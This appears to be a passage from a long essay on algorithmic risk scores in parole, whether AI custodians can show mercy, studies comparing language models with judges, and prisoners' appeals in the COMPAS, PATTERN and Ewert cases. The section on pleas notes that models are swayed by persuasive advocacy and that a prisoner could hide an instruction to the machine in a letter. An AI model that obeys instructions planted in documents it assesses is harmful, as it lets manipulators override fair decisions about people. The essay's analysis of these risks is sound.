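A series of human choices together decided Alexander's case, even though an algorithm produced his risk rating. Researchers chose which past releases to study and which facts to count, and someone set the cutoff for a "moderate" rating. The legislature decided how that rating would affect a prisoner, but the law doesn't name TIGER or define "low-risk". It allows the use of any validated instrument that the corrections secretary approves.

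The secretary's power is easy to overlook. If the department approved a new version of the tool with a slightly different cut-off that moved 2,000 of the 13,000 people into the low-risk group, those 2,000 would meet this requirement for parole eligibility without a hearing or a vote in the legislature. The department could exclude as many people in the same way. No member of the parole board has ever had that much influence over who is released.

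In Dworkin's terms, the board had weak discretion over whether Alexander was ready for release. The designers had something closer to strong discretion over what counted as evidence, since no statute required them to include marijuana convictions or leave out completed courses. The American guidelines similarly moved power from judges to prosecutors.

Moving discretion to the people who design a rule has advantages. They can consult evidence on thousands of cases, publish their reasons and correct a mistake for everyone at once. But the designers never meet the prisoner, and the prisoner can't tell them what they have missed. In Louisiana the public has had little chance to tell them either. Alexander said that prisoners had "no idea of how they come up with these scores".

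Unlike TIGER, an AI custodian could have discretion of its own. A state could tell a language model to release prisoners who are ready and let it decide what "ready" means in each case. Researchers have begun to test how language models judge legal cases. If every panel used the same model, the outcome would depend less on who was sitting that day. But the model's severity would apply to the whole state, and no prisoner could hope for a more lenient panel next time.

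Louisiana's abandoned voting rule was a better way to combine a score with human judgement. A low-risk prisoner who met the other conditions needed two votes out of three, and a moderate-risk prisoner needed all three. The score made release easier or harder in proportion to the evidence, but the board could still decide that it was wrong about someone. The board might well have refused Calvin Alexander under that rule, but he would have had his hearing in September.

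## Mercy, and whether a machine can show it

Calvin Alexander could have asked a parole board to release him because a nearly blind man of 70 in a wheelchair is unlikely to commit another crime, or because he had suffered enough. A risk score has some bearing on the first reason. The second is a request for mercy, and would be even if he were dangerous.

### What mercy is and what resembles it

What sets mercy apart is its motive, which is concern for a person who has no right to leniency. Prisoners also get lighter treatment for other reasons, which people often confuse with mercy:

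- Equity corrects a rule that fits a case badly. If a prisoner on day release comes back two hours late because he stopped to help at a road accident, an officer who overlooks it is applying the curfew as its authors would have wanted.
- Leniency is any lighter treatment, whatever the motive. A state that frees people because its cells are full is lenient.
- Clemency is the legal power of a president, governor or monarch to pardon people or shorten their sentences. Its holder may use it out of mercy, but also to correct a wrongful conviction or to please a donor.
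- Release because of low risk depends on a forecast of what the prisoner will do, and concern for the prisoner need not come into it.

Abdelbaset al-Megrahi's release in 2009 is an unusually pure example of mercy. He was serving a life sentence in Scotland for murdering 270 people by bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, and he had terminal cancer. Kenny MacAskill, the Scottish justice secretary, let him go home to Libya to die. MacAskill said that Scottish justice demanded that "judgment be imposed but compassion be available", without arguing that the sentence was wrong or that al-Megrahi had earned his freedom. Many of the victims' relatives were appalled, and more so when al-Megrahi, whose doctors had given him about three months, lived almost three years.

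### Seneca and Nussbaum

The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote *On Mercy* in about AD 55 for his pupil Nero, who had become emperor as a teenager. One of his definitions of mercy is the leniency of a superior towards an inferior in fixing punishments. He distinguishes mercy from pity, which he considers a defect of the mind, because a wise ruler can help people who are weeping without weeping himself. He also writes that mercy has freedom of decision and judges by what is fair and good instead of by a legal formula. A machine can help people without weeping, so it might do well on the first point, but a points table like Burgess's cannot exercise freedom of decision because it only applies a formula.

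Nero later had his mother killed and ordered Seneca to kill himself. Seneca's treatise on mercy did not protect even its author, because a ruler's mercy depends on the ruler's character.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum built on Seneca in "Equity and Mercy" (1993). She starts from the Greek word *epieikeia*, which meant both fitting a judgement to the particular case and being gentle in punishing. The two don't obviously belong together, because a closer look at someone's circumstances might show that the person is worse than they seemed. Nussbaum argues that wrongdoing usually has a history of obstacles behind it, such as poverty or a brutal childhood. A judge who follows that history, as a reader follows a character through a novel, will tend to find reasons to punish less. The judge still finds the person guilty, but shows mercy in deciding how much to punish them.

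Nussbaum may be too hopeful about what a long file contains, since it can also reveal cruelty that the charge sheet left out. But if she is right that mercy begins with close reading, a language model that can read a whole dossier at least has the right material, which a thirteen-item form omits.

### Murphy's dilemma

Jeffrie Murphy, an American legal philosopher, argued in the 1980s that official mercy is either a part of justice or a breach of it. Suppose a judge gives a robber three years instead of six. If three years is the right sentence, perhaps because someone threatened the robber into taking part, then justice requires it and the judge has shown good judgement but no mercy. If nothing about the robber justifies the shorter sentence, then six years is the just sentence and the judge has acted unjustly.

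Murphy thought private people could escape this dilemma. A creditor may let a poor debtor off because the debt is hers to forgive. But a judge has no such debt to forgive, and she has a duty to the public to impose the punishment the law requires.

Justice rarely picks out a single correct sentence, though the dilemma assumes it does. If anything from three to six years would be just for this robbery, a judge who chooses three because the robber's mother is dying wrongs nobody. Custody leaves a lot of room for this kind of mercy, since justice hardly dictates which cell a grieving prisoner sleeps in or whether he gets an extra visit. But this reply doesn't cover al-Megrahi, because eight years in a Scottish prison for 270 murders is less than most people would call just. Anyone defending his release has to say, as MacAskill did, that a state should care about more than justice.

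In "Against Mercy" (2004), the American law professor Dan Markel objected to leniency based on facts that arouse compassion but have nothing to do with blame. He accepted lighter sentences for people who were less to blame. But if two women commit the same fraud and a judge spares one because her letter moved him, the other serves longer because her letter was less moving. Markel thought that officials in a democracy committed to equality before the law should not have the power to grant such leniency.

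This is a much better argument against erratic mercy than against mercy in general. A judge who spared every defendant with a dying child would at least treat those defendants alike. Hundreds of judges can't coordinate well enough to be that consistent, but one model deciding every case in a state could be. Markel would still object that defendants with healthy children got no mercy, but he would have less reason to complain about the model than about the judges.

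In "The Ascent of the Administrative State and the Demise of Mercy" (2008), Rachel Barkow, another American law professor, links the growth of government agencies in the United States to the decline of pardons and to growing suspicion of juries that acquit the guilty out of sympathy. Agencies have to follow published rules, give reasons and submit to court review, and people used to that standard come to regard an unexplained pardon as arbitrary. If Barkow is right, an AI custodian would probably start with little room for mercy, because the officials approving it would want a list of permitted grounds for release that an auditor could check.

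### A war criminal's appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares language models with real judges in cases where sympathy and the law conflict. It repeats an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided a fictional version of a real appeal to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes, and the question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

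Some judges received an earlier ruling that no such proof was necessary, which supported the conviction, and the rest received one that pointed towards acquittal. The experimenters also varied the defendant, who was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's attitude was not supposed to affect the legal question.

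Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 times in each of the four conditions. The model received the agreed facts and both sides' briefs word for word, but only summaries of the precedent and of the trial judgment, which was too long for it to process. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report. The table's law students took part in a later version of the experiment.

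| Defendant | Precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | For conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unrepentant | For conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Remorseful | Against conviction | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unrepentant | Against conviction | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed greatly only when the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported conviction. In those cases, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

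That gap depends on very few people. The reported figures imply that this condition had ten judges, four of whom upheld the conviction. The judges were also more likely to uphold the remorseful man's conviction when the precedent was against it than when the precedent supported it. Neither law nor mercy explains this, which suggests that chance played some part.

GPT-4o did not follow precedent perfectly either, upholding about three-quarters of the convictions even when precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned from its training texts that appeal courts usually affirm. This should worry a prison system, because a custodian that usually upholds earlier decisions will tend to keep people in their cells.

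It is doubtful that the judges were showing mercy. They had to decide whether Horvat was guilty, not how long to punish him, and the law did not allow them to acquit him for being sorry. None of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. If they acquitted him because they liked him, Markel's objection applies in full and GPT-4o behaved better than they did.

Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view. They argue that the model decided like the students, so it must be the worse judge unless we think students make better judges than professionals do. This argument is too hasty, since students could be better at ignoring irrelevant facts and still be worse at almost everything else a judge does. Not all judges feel free to bend the law, either. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), a conversation between bankruptcy judge Norton and law professor Rapoport, Norton says that if the law compels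 her to set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it".

### Asking the model to act like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more as the judges had:

1. They asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every condition.
2. They told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should do so too. Its opinions then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work and dismissed it as irrelevant.
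3. They gave it "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies try cavers who killed and ate a companion to survive. It predicted that two of the five would acquit Horvat. But when Posner and Saran told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.
4. They asked it to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment, which made no difference.
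5. They asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. This was the only prompt that made the defendant's character matter to a measurable degree.

In the last result, as Posner and Saran describe it, the model approved of the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did. Yet they present this result as bringing the model closer to the judges. The third result is more informative. GPT-4o could predict that a judge with another philosophy would acquit, but adopting that philosophy changed only how it justified the conviction.

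Posner and Saran also ran the experiment 14 more times, with other models and settings. The results of twelve of these runs were closer to the students' than to the judges'. In the eight runs where the model could read every document in full, sympathy helped the defendant in three, hurt him in one and made no significant difference in four. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries had hidden the sympathetic details from GPT-4o. This seems unlikely, because by their own account those details appeared only in the facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had in full. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models they tried, showed no response to sympathy and differed from the judges by about 60 points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

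### Damages after a car accident

A second experiment gave a newer model a civil case that did not involve custody or punishment. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges who had decided which state's law governed the damages after a car accident. A court had valued a passenger's pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. Half the versions used a fixed rule that pointed to the state where the accident happened, while the others used a looser standard that pointed to the state where the passenger and driver both lived. The experimenters also varied whether the passenger or the driver was more likeable.

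GPT-5 chose the legally expected state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so only 52 per cent of the time. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more likeable person.

However, the judges tended to depart from the law by avoiding the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent, and they avoided it more often under the loose standard than under the fixed rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to compensate a badly injured woman for only a third of her losses. They also concede that the loose standard may have allowed the judges to avoid the cap, in which case the judges made fewer mistakes than the 52 per cent figure implies.

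Even on this reading, the judges were not merciful, because they were giving the passenger what they thought she was owed. This came partly at the expense of the driver, who would have to pay about half of the full award himself. But the case does show judges caring about how a rule affects a person in front of them. GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models avoided the cap in a similar way, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. If newer models follow the law more literally, a state that wants a merciful machine can't simply wait for a more capable one.

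### Law or justice, but not both

In both of these experiments, the law required the decision-maker to ignore sympathy, so a model that ignored it was arguably doing its job. But the law gives a parole board some discretion, so a model in that role would need to be able to take account of a rule and still give weight to a person's circumstances.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that collected about 50,000 decisions on short case descriptions. The people balanced the law against fairness, while the models largely ignored justice when told to apply the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained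 far more rigid than the people.

This finding is the most relevant to custody, and it is discouraging. A custodian instructed to apply the release rules would show no mercy, and one instructed to do what is just would ignore the rules. Mercy requires something between the two, because a merciful official accepts that the sentence is valid and shortens it anyway. However, the models in this study are no longer the latest, and a developer could train a model for this task instead of only instructing it.

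### Consistent sentences and biased ones

Sentencing is closer to mercy than appeals are, because the judge can usually choose from a range of sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), from the University of Haifa, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study treats as a sign of greater accuracy. In *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study also from Haifa, models' sentences correlated strongly with those courts had imposed in real cases and were about as severe.

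The finding about consistency is useful, but the one about accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. If five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime, their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A machine that printed "7 years" without reading the file would differ from it by only 1. Measuring judges by their distance from the average also counts unusually merciful sentences as errors, just like unusually cruel ones.

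A sentencer can be consistent on average and still respond to the wrong facts. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese court documents by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was open to the public. They asked 16 models for a sentence and checked whether the changed detail altered it. They found inconsistency and bias throughout, and the bias was strongest for demographic details. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer. More accurate predictions of the human sentences went with more bias, possibly because those sentences were biased too. If so, matching human sentences is a poor test of whether a machine is fit to sentence people.

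One study shows how hard it can be to tell bias from mercy. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) asked two older open models to sentence shoplifters under Polish law. They varied the thief's gender, the number of children from none to five, and the value of the stolen item from 1,000 to 10,000 złoty. The sentences differed significantly, particularly in how the models treated women with children. The researchers count all three factors as legally irrelevant. That is surprising for the value, since stealing ten times as much does more harm, and debatable for children, since sparing a parent for the sake of a child at home is one of the most familiar forms of mercy. A judge who spared mothers but not fathers for this reason would show both mercy and bias.

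A smaller study, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), found that DeepSeek V3.1 gave an embezzling doctor a sentence about a year longer than an embezzling receptionist's. Other models showed only slight differences, in both directions. The evidence is weak because the study used ten runs per prompt.

### Does mercy need feeling?

The most natural reason to deny that a machine can be merciful is that it feels nothing. Concern for a prisoner seems to involve minding what happens to him, and something that has never been ill or lonely may not know what another year in a cell would cost him. (Whether judges must be able to stand in the defendant's place is a separate matter, which concerns their right to judge at all.)

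Seneca thought a wise ruler could be merciful without feeling pity, and most of us would probably agree with him about people. Suppose a parole board member has read so many case files that she no longer feels anything when she opens one about a dying man. She votes to send him home because she thinks making him die in a cell, away from his children, would do more harm than keeping him there could do good. His family would call her merciful. They would not say the same of a colleague who wept over the file but voted to keep him in prison.

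Defenders of the claim can argue only that the board member must have grieved at some time in her life and that her judgement draws on it, whereas a language model has only other people's descriptions of grief. This is a good reason to expect a machine to make mistakes about suffering. But in this version feeling matters because it helps someone understand suffering, and there are other ways to understand it. A doctor who has never had cancer can learn from patients what it does to them.

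Feeling may still matter to the person who receives mercy. A prisoner who learns that the board took pity on him gains something besides his freedom. A machine that felt nothing could not give him that, though he would presumably still accept the freedom.

### A machine that cuts sentences at random

Suppose a board shortens 10 of every 100 sentences by two years each, out of mercy. The state then replaces the board with a machine that picks 10 of every 100 prisoners by lot and takes two years off each of their sentences. The machine remits as much punishment as the board did, so the yearly totals alone would show no difference.

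Suppose a parole board would release ten of a hundred prisoners two years early, and a machine instead picks ten of the hundred at random. The prisoners would certainly notice the difference. On average, nine of the ten people the board would have spared serve the extra two years, and nine others go home early in their place, perhaps including a man who has been terrorising the wing. The machine is as lenient as the board, but it isn't merciful to anyone, because nothing about a prisoner's life affects its choice. A low average sentence or a high release rate therefore can't prove that a machine is merciful.

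If the machine had feelings and grieved over every file before drawing lots, it would still not be merciful in a way that helped the right people. If it had no feelings but picked the same ten prisoners as the board, because of the same facts, it would have most of what the lottery lacked. This suggests that responding to reasons matters more to mercy than feeling does.

The lottery is not absurd, though. Since nobody has a right to mercy, no prisoner who lost could claim to have been cheated. It would also not favour prisoners of one race or those with good lawyers. And the judges who gave anything from three to twenty years for the same extortion showed that human justice is already partly a lottery.

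The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers a lecture in which Posner said he would rather have a person than a language model toss the coin in close cases, "so we can argue about it". Nobody can argue with a coin toss, even a person's, but we can ask the person whether the case was really so close. We can also ask a board why it spared one dying man and not another. The state that runs the lottery can't give such a reason for any particular prisoner.

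### Responding to the right reasons

On the second claim, a custodian is merciful if it reduces hardship because of the right facts and would have decided differently without them. People disagree about which facts count, but most would include grave illness, old age, remorse and children who need their parent. This claim has the advantage of being testable. Researchers can give a machine the same file with and without a diagnosis of terminal cancer, then change only the prisoner's name, which should make no difference.

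The evidence that AI systems can show mercy is poor so far. GPT-4o gave Horvat no credit for his remorse even when prompted to, and the models that Hu and colleagues tested changed their sentences because of facts that should not have affected them. There is some evidence of a related skill. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which some models' judgements of whether someone had broken a rule depended on the rule's wording and purpose in much the same way as people's did. Equity requires this skill, but mercy requires more, since a rule's wording and purpose may both clearly apply to a prisoner who ought to be spared.

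Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that no amount of such evidence would be enough. Even if an AI system could accurately predict what a good judge would decide, it would do so from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, a valid judgment has to rest on a rationale, but a model might shorten a sick woman's sentence only because files that mention hospitals tend to end in shorter sentences.

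This objection is strong, because such a correlation is most likely to fail in a case unlike any in the training texts, and those are often the cases that call for mercy. But nobody can observe a judge's reasons directly either. The judges who acquitted Horvat wrote about the law and left out his remorse, and we infer only from the pattern of their votes that it moved some of them. If a machine's decisions varied with the right facts across thousands of new and strange cases, which no model has yet come close to achieving, it would be hard to say what was missing apart from the feeling.

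### Writing mercy down as a rule

The third claim is that mercy doesn't require a judge of any kind, because legislators can write it down. American federal policy on compassionate release already does some of this. A court may consider shortening a prisoner's sentence if he is at least 65, his health is seriously deteriorating because of age, and he has served ten years or three-quarters of his term, whichever is less. A simple program could check most of these conditions. Calvin Alexander would probably have qualified if he had been a federal prisoner.

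Murphy's dilemma applies here too. If the rule guaranteed release to everyone who met its conditions, they would have a right to it, and the official who let them go would be obeying the law rather than showing mercy. The prisoners are unlikely to care about this distinction. It seems more accurate to call the legislators merciful for writing the rule, since the machine would be carrying out their decision. Much ordinary mercy could work this way, and it would reach people who now depend on an official's mood.

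Officials who write down their grounds for mercy may not follow them. In 2014 the US Justice Department published criteria for prisoners who wanted President Obama to shorten their sentences, including ten years served, good conduct and no history of violence. The US Sentencing Commission later found that only 86 of the 1,696 people who received a shorter sentence under the initiative met all the criteria. It also found that 1,025 drug offenders in prison when the initiative began appeared to meet them all, but only 54 of them got a shorter sentence.

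A machine that applied the published list would have chosen mostly different people, though not clearly worse ones. The officials may have found good reasons in the files that weren't on the list, or they may have been inconsistent and passed over 971 people who had at least as strong a claim. Applying the list would have been fairer to those 971, but most of the people who got out were better off with the officials' approach.

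In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court gave the main reason for not relying on a list alone. It struck down automatic death sentences for murder partly because they left no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". Legislators can list the frailties they have thought of, such as age and cancer. Someone must still have the power to act when a prisoner has one they didn't think of, and a system that only applies the list can't do that.

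### Pleas, and machines that fall for them

An AI custodian that can be moved by a prisoner's situation might also be swayed by how well the prisoner describes it. Human boards have this problem too. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the Supreme Court let a trial judge tell jurors in a death penalty case not to be swayed by mere sentiment or sympathy, even though they also had to consider the defendant's background and character.

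Language models are open to persuasion. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes experiments in which four models of varying quality acted as advocates and other models judged their arguments. The cases came from real appeals in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States in which the human judges had disagreed. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, over 24,000 runs, so the better advocates did not get better cases. The quality of the advocate made a significant difference in all 20 models or set-ups. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 to more than 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

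Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats some persuadability as desirable, because a judge who can't be persuaded has no reason to hear the parties. We don't know whether human judges would do better, since nobody gave them the same arguments. We also don't know how far a prisoner's plea would move a model, because the study used legal arguments, not letters about a sick child. Still, a judge that sides with the better advocate nine times in ten would put a prisoner who writes badly at a disadvantage.

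AI could also make pleas worthless as evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 prisoners are remorseful, and 14 of those 20 write a convincing letter, as do 16 of the other 80. A prisoner who writes a convincing letter then has a 47 per cent chance of being remorseful, compared with 20 per cent for prisoners in general. Once every prisoner can get a language model to write the letter, all 100 letters are convincing and the chance falls back to 20 per cent. A machine could then keep freeing people who send convincing letters, whether or not they are remorseful, or learn to ignore all the letters, including the 20 sincere ones.

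Having one machine for a whole state makes this worse. A prisoner who learns what sways a particular board member may not face that member next time, but a phrase that reliably sways the machine would work for everyone and would spread to every prison within weeks. Someone might even hide an instruction to the machine in a letter, since language models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they are meant to assess.

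The best defence against false pleas is to make mercy depend on facts that are hard to fake. A hospital can confirm a diagnosis, and a nurse who has looked after a prisoner for a year knows whether he can still dress himself. Remorse is harder to verify, but years of conduct are better evidence of it than a letter. Al-Megrahi's case shows that even medical evidence can mislead, but the error there was in the prognosis and didn't require anyone to believe a false plea. Doctors and machines may get better at prognosis.

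A machine could also help prisoners who never ask for release. Someone with dementia may be unable to write a letter, and someone who can't read may not know that compassionate release exists. A machine could search every file in a prison system each night for people who are dying, disabled or very old, and send their names to a board. It would not have to feel or decide anything to do this. The board could first consider the prisoners for whom nobody else had asked.

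## Appeal against a machine's decision

A prisoner who asks for mercy may accept that the decision against him was correct. A prisoner who appeals says that it was wrong and asks someone else to look at it again. A working appeal has six parts:

1. Notice: the prisoner learns of the decision and of the machine's part in it.
2. Reasons: they are specific enough for him to answer.
3. Access to the evidence: he can see which facts the machine used, where they came from and how they led to the result.
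4. An independent reviewer: this person did not make the decision and does not answer to whoever did.
5. Power to change the outcome: the reviewer can order a release or a lower security level, and not just recommend one.
6. Speed: the answer comes while it can still make a difference.

An appeal can fail if any one of these is missing. Even a perfect hearing before an independent judge doesn't help someone who has already served the full sentence. Speed matters especially at parole, because the wait for another hearing after a refusal can be long. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) reports waits of up to 15 years in some American states.

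### What the law guarantees

American constitutional law gives parole applicants few procedural rights. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to leave prison before a valid sentence ends. Nebraska's statute did give prisoners some expectation of release, but the Court held that the parole board only had to let a prisoner speak and tell him where he fell short. The board did not have to set out its evidence.

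*Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011) confirmed how low this standard is. Two California prisoners argued that the evidence did not support keeping them in prison. The Court answered that they had been able to speak, see their records and learn why they were denied parole, and that federal courts should not have looked further. A federal court can therefore check that a hearing took place but not whether the result was right. Where state law merely permits parole, federal courts have generally required even less, and a federal appeals court held in 2001 that New York's law is of this kind.

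The Court required so little in *Greenholtz* because it saw parole as a prediction based on many imponderables, which no particular set of facts could settle, and so it doubted that a fuller hearing would help much. That argument is much weaker when a score decides parole. There is a right answer to whether a program added up a prisoner's points correctly, and a clerk with the formula could find it in minutes.

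The non-binding Nelson Mandela Rules are more generous. They let prisoners complain to the central prison administration and to a court or other competent authority, without censorship of the substance. The prison must reply promptly, and if it rejects the complaint or delays unduly, the prisoner may take it to a judicial or other authority. These provisions cover independence and speed fairly well, but they are of limited use to a prisoner who can't find out what to complain about.

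### Four things to contest

A prisoner who thinks a machine got his case wrong may have any of four complaints, and each needs different proof.

| What is wrong | Example | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| An input | The form lists a fight he was not in | His own prison record |
| The rule or cut-off | The formula counts old convictions twice | The formula and its points |
| The model's validity for people like him | Nobody tested the tool on his population | A study of many similar prisoners |
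| The outcome in his case | The score was correct but should not have decided the matter | Knowledge of what did decide it |

Bliss and colleagues point out that American consumers can see the data a credit agency holds about them and have mistakes corrected, but can't question the formula used to calculate their score. They consider this inadequate where someone's liberty is at stake, and would exclude proprietary systems from pretrial detention, sentencing, parole and prison classification.

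### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez had a simple complaint about a wrong answer on a form. At 16 he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died, and he went to prison for second-degree murder. By 2016 he had served 26 years, trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. He had a job and a home waiting for him. That July the New York parole board refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

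Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer Rodríguez wrote to for help, explains in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) what had happened. Question 19 on New York's version of COMPAS asked the evaluator whether the person appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes. He could easily show that this was wrong, but he couldn't show that it mattered, because COMPAS's maker kept the weights secret.

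Rodríguez worked around this by comparing his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was strong evidence, but it did not prove what Rodríguez's own score would have been, because the secret formula might combine the answers differently for different people.

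In September 2016 a prison rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the board should not see the original score, but nobody changed the answer. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score. The commissioners noted how young he had been and granted parole. He left prison in mid-May, ten months after the refusal, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

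Rodríguez had notice, a reason and, thanks to his fellow prisoners, evidence. He even persuaded the prison's staff, but nobody with the power to correct the score would do so before his hearing. He was released because the board could disregard the score, which Louisiana's board could not do for Calvin Alexander.

New York prisoners sometimes win appeals that involve COMPAS. The New York State Board of Parole, in an *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021), reversed the refusal to release Adolfo Rodriguez because the panel had failed to consider his COMPAS results or had departed from them. The panel had refused him in November 2020, his lawyer submitted the appeal the following June, and the board mailed its decision in September. A month earlier, a judge of the Supreme Court of the State of New York (2021) had granted a prisoner's petition that raised COMPAS and the thin reasoning of the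 refusal. A successful challenge usually leads to a new interview, so a prisoner who wins may still stay in prison. Rodriguez's argument would not have helped Glenn, whose panel had followed the score too closely.

### PATTERN's wrong points

A prisoner can check every answer on his form without knowing that the points assigned to those answers are wrong. This happened in American federal prisons, which use a tool called PATTERN to rate prisoners' risk. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn time credits towards an earlier release by taking courses and other programmes, but they generally need a minimum or low risk rating to use the credits.

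In 2020 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, hired two outside consultants to check the risk assessment tool. Its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists what they found in the data and code. Three items carried the wrong points and one cut-off was wrong. On the women's scale for violent reoffending, for instance, the longest criminal records counted for 20 points instead of 10, and 20 points alone were enough for a medium rating.

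The developers had also made mistakes in building the model. Their data counted each day of work in a prison factory as a separate completed programme, and the variable for completed courses actually recorded participation. The consultants corrected the variables, recalculated the weights and applied the new version to everyone in federal custody on one day in November 2020. Of 130,669 people, 14,170 changed category. Of those, 5,130 men and 348 women crossed the line between low and medium that governs the time credits.

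Correcting the errors moved 2,793 men down to low risk and 2,337 up from it. Appeals would never have exposed the errors in a prisoner's favour, because no prisoner complains that his score is too favourable. They would probably not have exposed the other errors either, because the published points were also wrong, and a prisoner who checked his score against them would have found no discrepancy.

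The institute first announced that the prison service would reassess all 14,170 people. It then lowered that number to 1,745 because the attorney general had not approved the recalculated version and the service would correct only the scoring errors in the existing one. A year later, WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) reported that about 14,000 people had still ended up in the wrong risk categories.

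According to the institute, nobody had yet lost time credits, because the pandemic had stopped most programmes. But the service also used PATTERN ratings as one factor in choosing whom to send home during the pandemic. The institute gave no count of people who stayed in prison because of a wrong rating.

The annual review that Congress required did far more than any individual appeal could have. Public pressure also helped. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that, after scholars and campaigners objected to racial disparities, the Justice Department planned changes that would make many more Black and Hispanic men eligible for programmes leading to earlier release. The tool used to predict reoffending still overestimated it for Black women compared with white women.

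### Jeffrey Ewert's eighteen years

Even a correct formula applied to correct facts may not work for a particular group. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, complained that the prison service was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. The tools had been developed using samples of other groups, and their results affected his security level, his requests for escorted leave and the service's recommendations on parole.

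He filed his first grievance in April 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. It closed the grievance in 2005, saying that a review was under way. The federal courts rejected his challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because they expected that review to produce an answer. He sued again, won at trial in 2015 and lost on appeal in 2016.

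The central question was whether Ewert had to prove that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous prisoners, as the appeal court required. His own expert thought cultural bias likely but couldn't say whether it was slight or profound, because the necessary research had not been done. Only the prison service had the records and money to do it. If prisoners have to supply such research, an institution can defeat any challenge to a tool by not studying it.

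In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that the country's correctional service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. To go on using its risk-assessment tools, the service had to research whether they worked for Indigenous people. The two dissenting judges thought that the duty covered only facts such as age and criminal record, and that Ewert should have challenged particular decisions instead. On their reading, prisoners could have used the statute to contest wrong facts in their records, but not a tool that produced wrong results from correct facts.

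Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law. The court rejected his constitutional claims and did not cancel any decision about him, so he would have to challenge each one separately. We can't tell whether better tools would have led to his release, because he had waived every parole hearing he was eligible for.

Progress since then has been slow. The Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) found that Canada still had no validated tool developed for or by Indigenous peoples. It also describes a review of 91 studies on 22 tools. Most of the tools met the minimum standard of accuracy, but most were less accurate for Indigenous people. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* concludes that the evidence now justifies using Static-99R, a revised version of one of the five tools Ewert challenged,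 but not the related Static-2002R. Ewert was right that the service should have checked its tools, even though the evidence now supports using one of them.

### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

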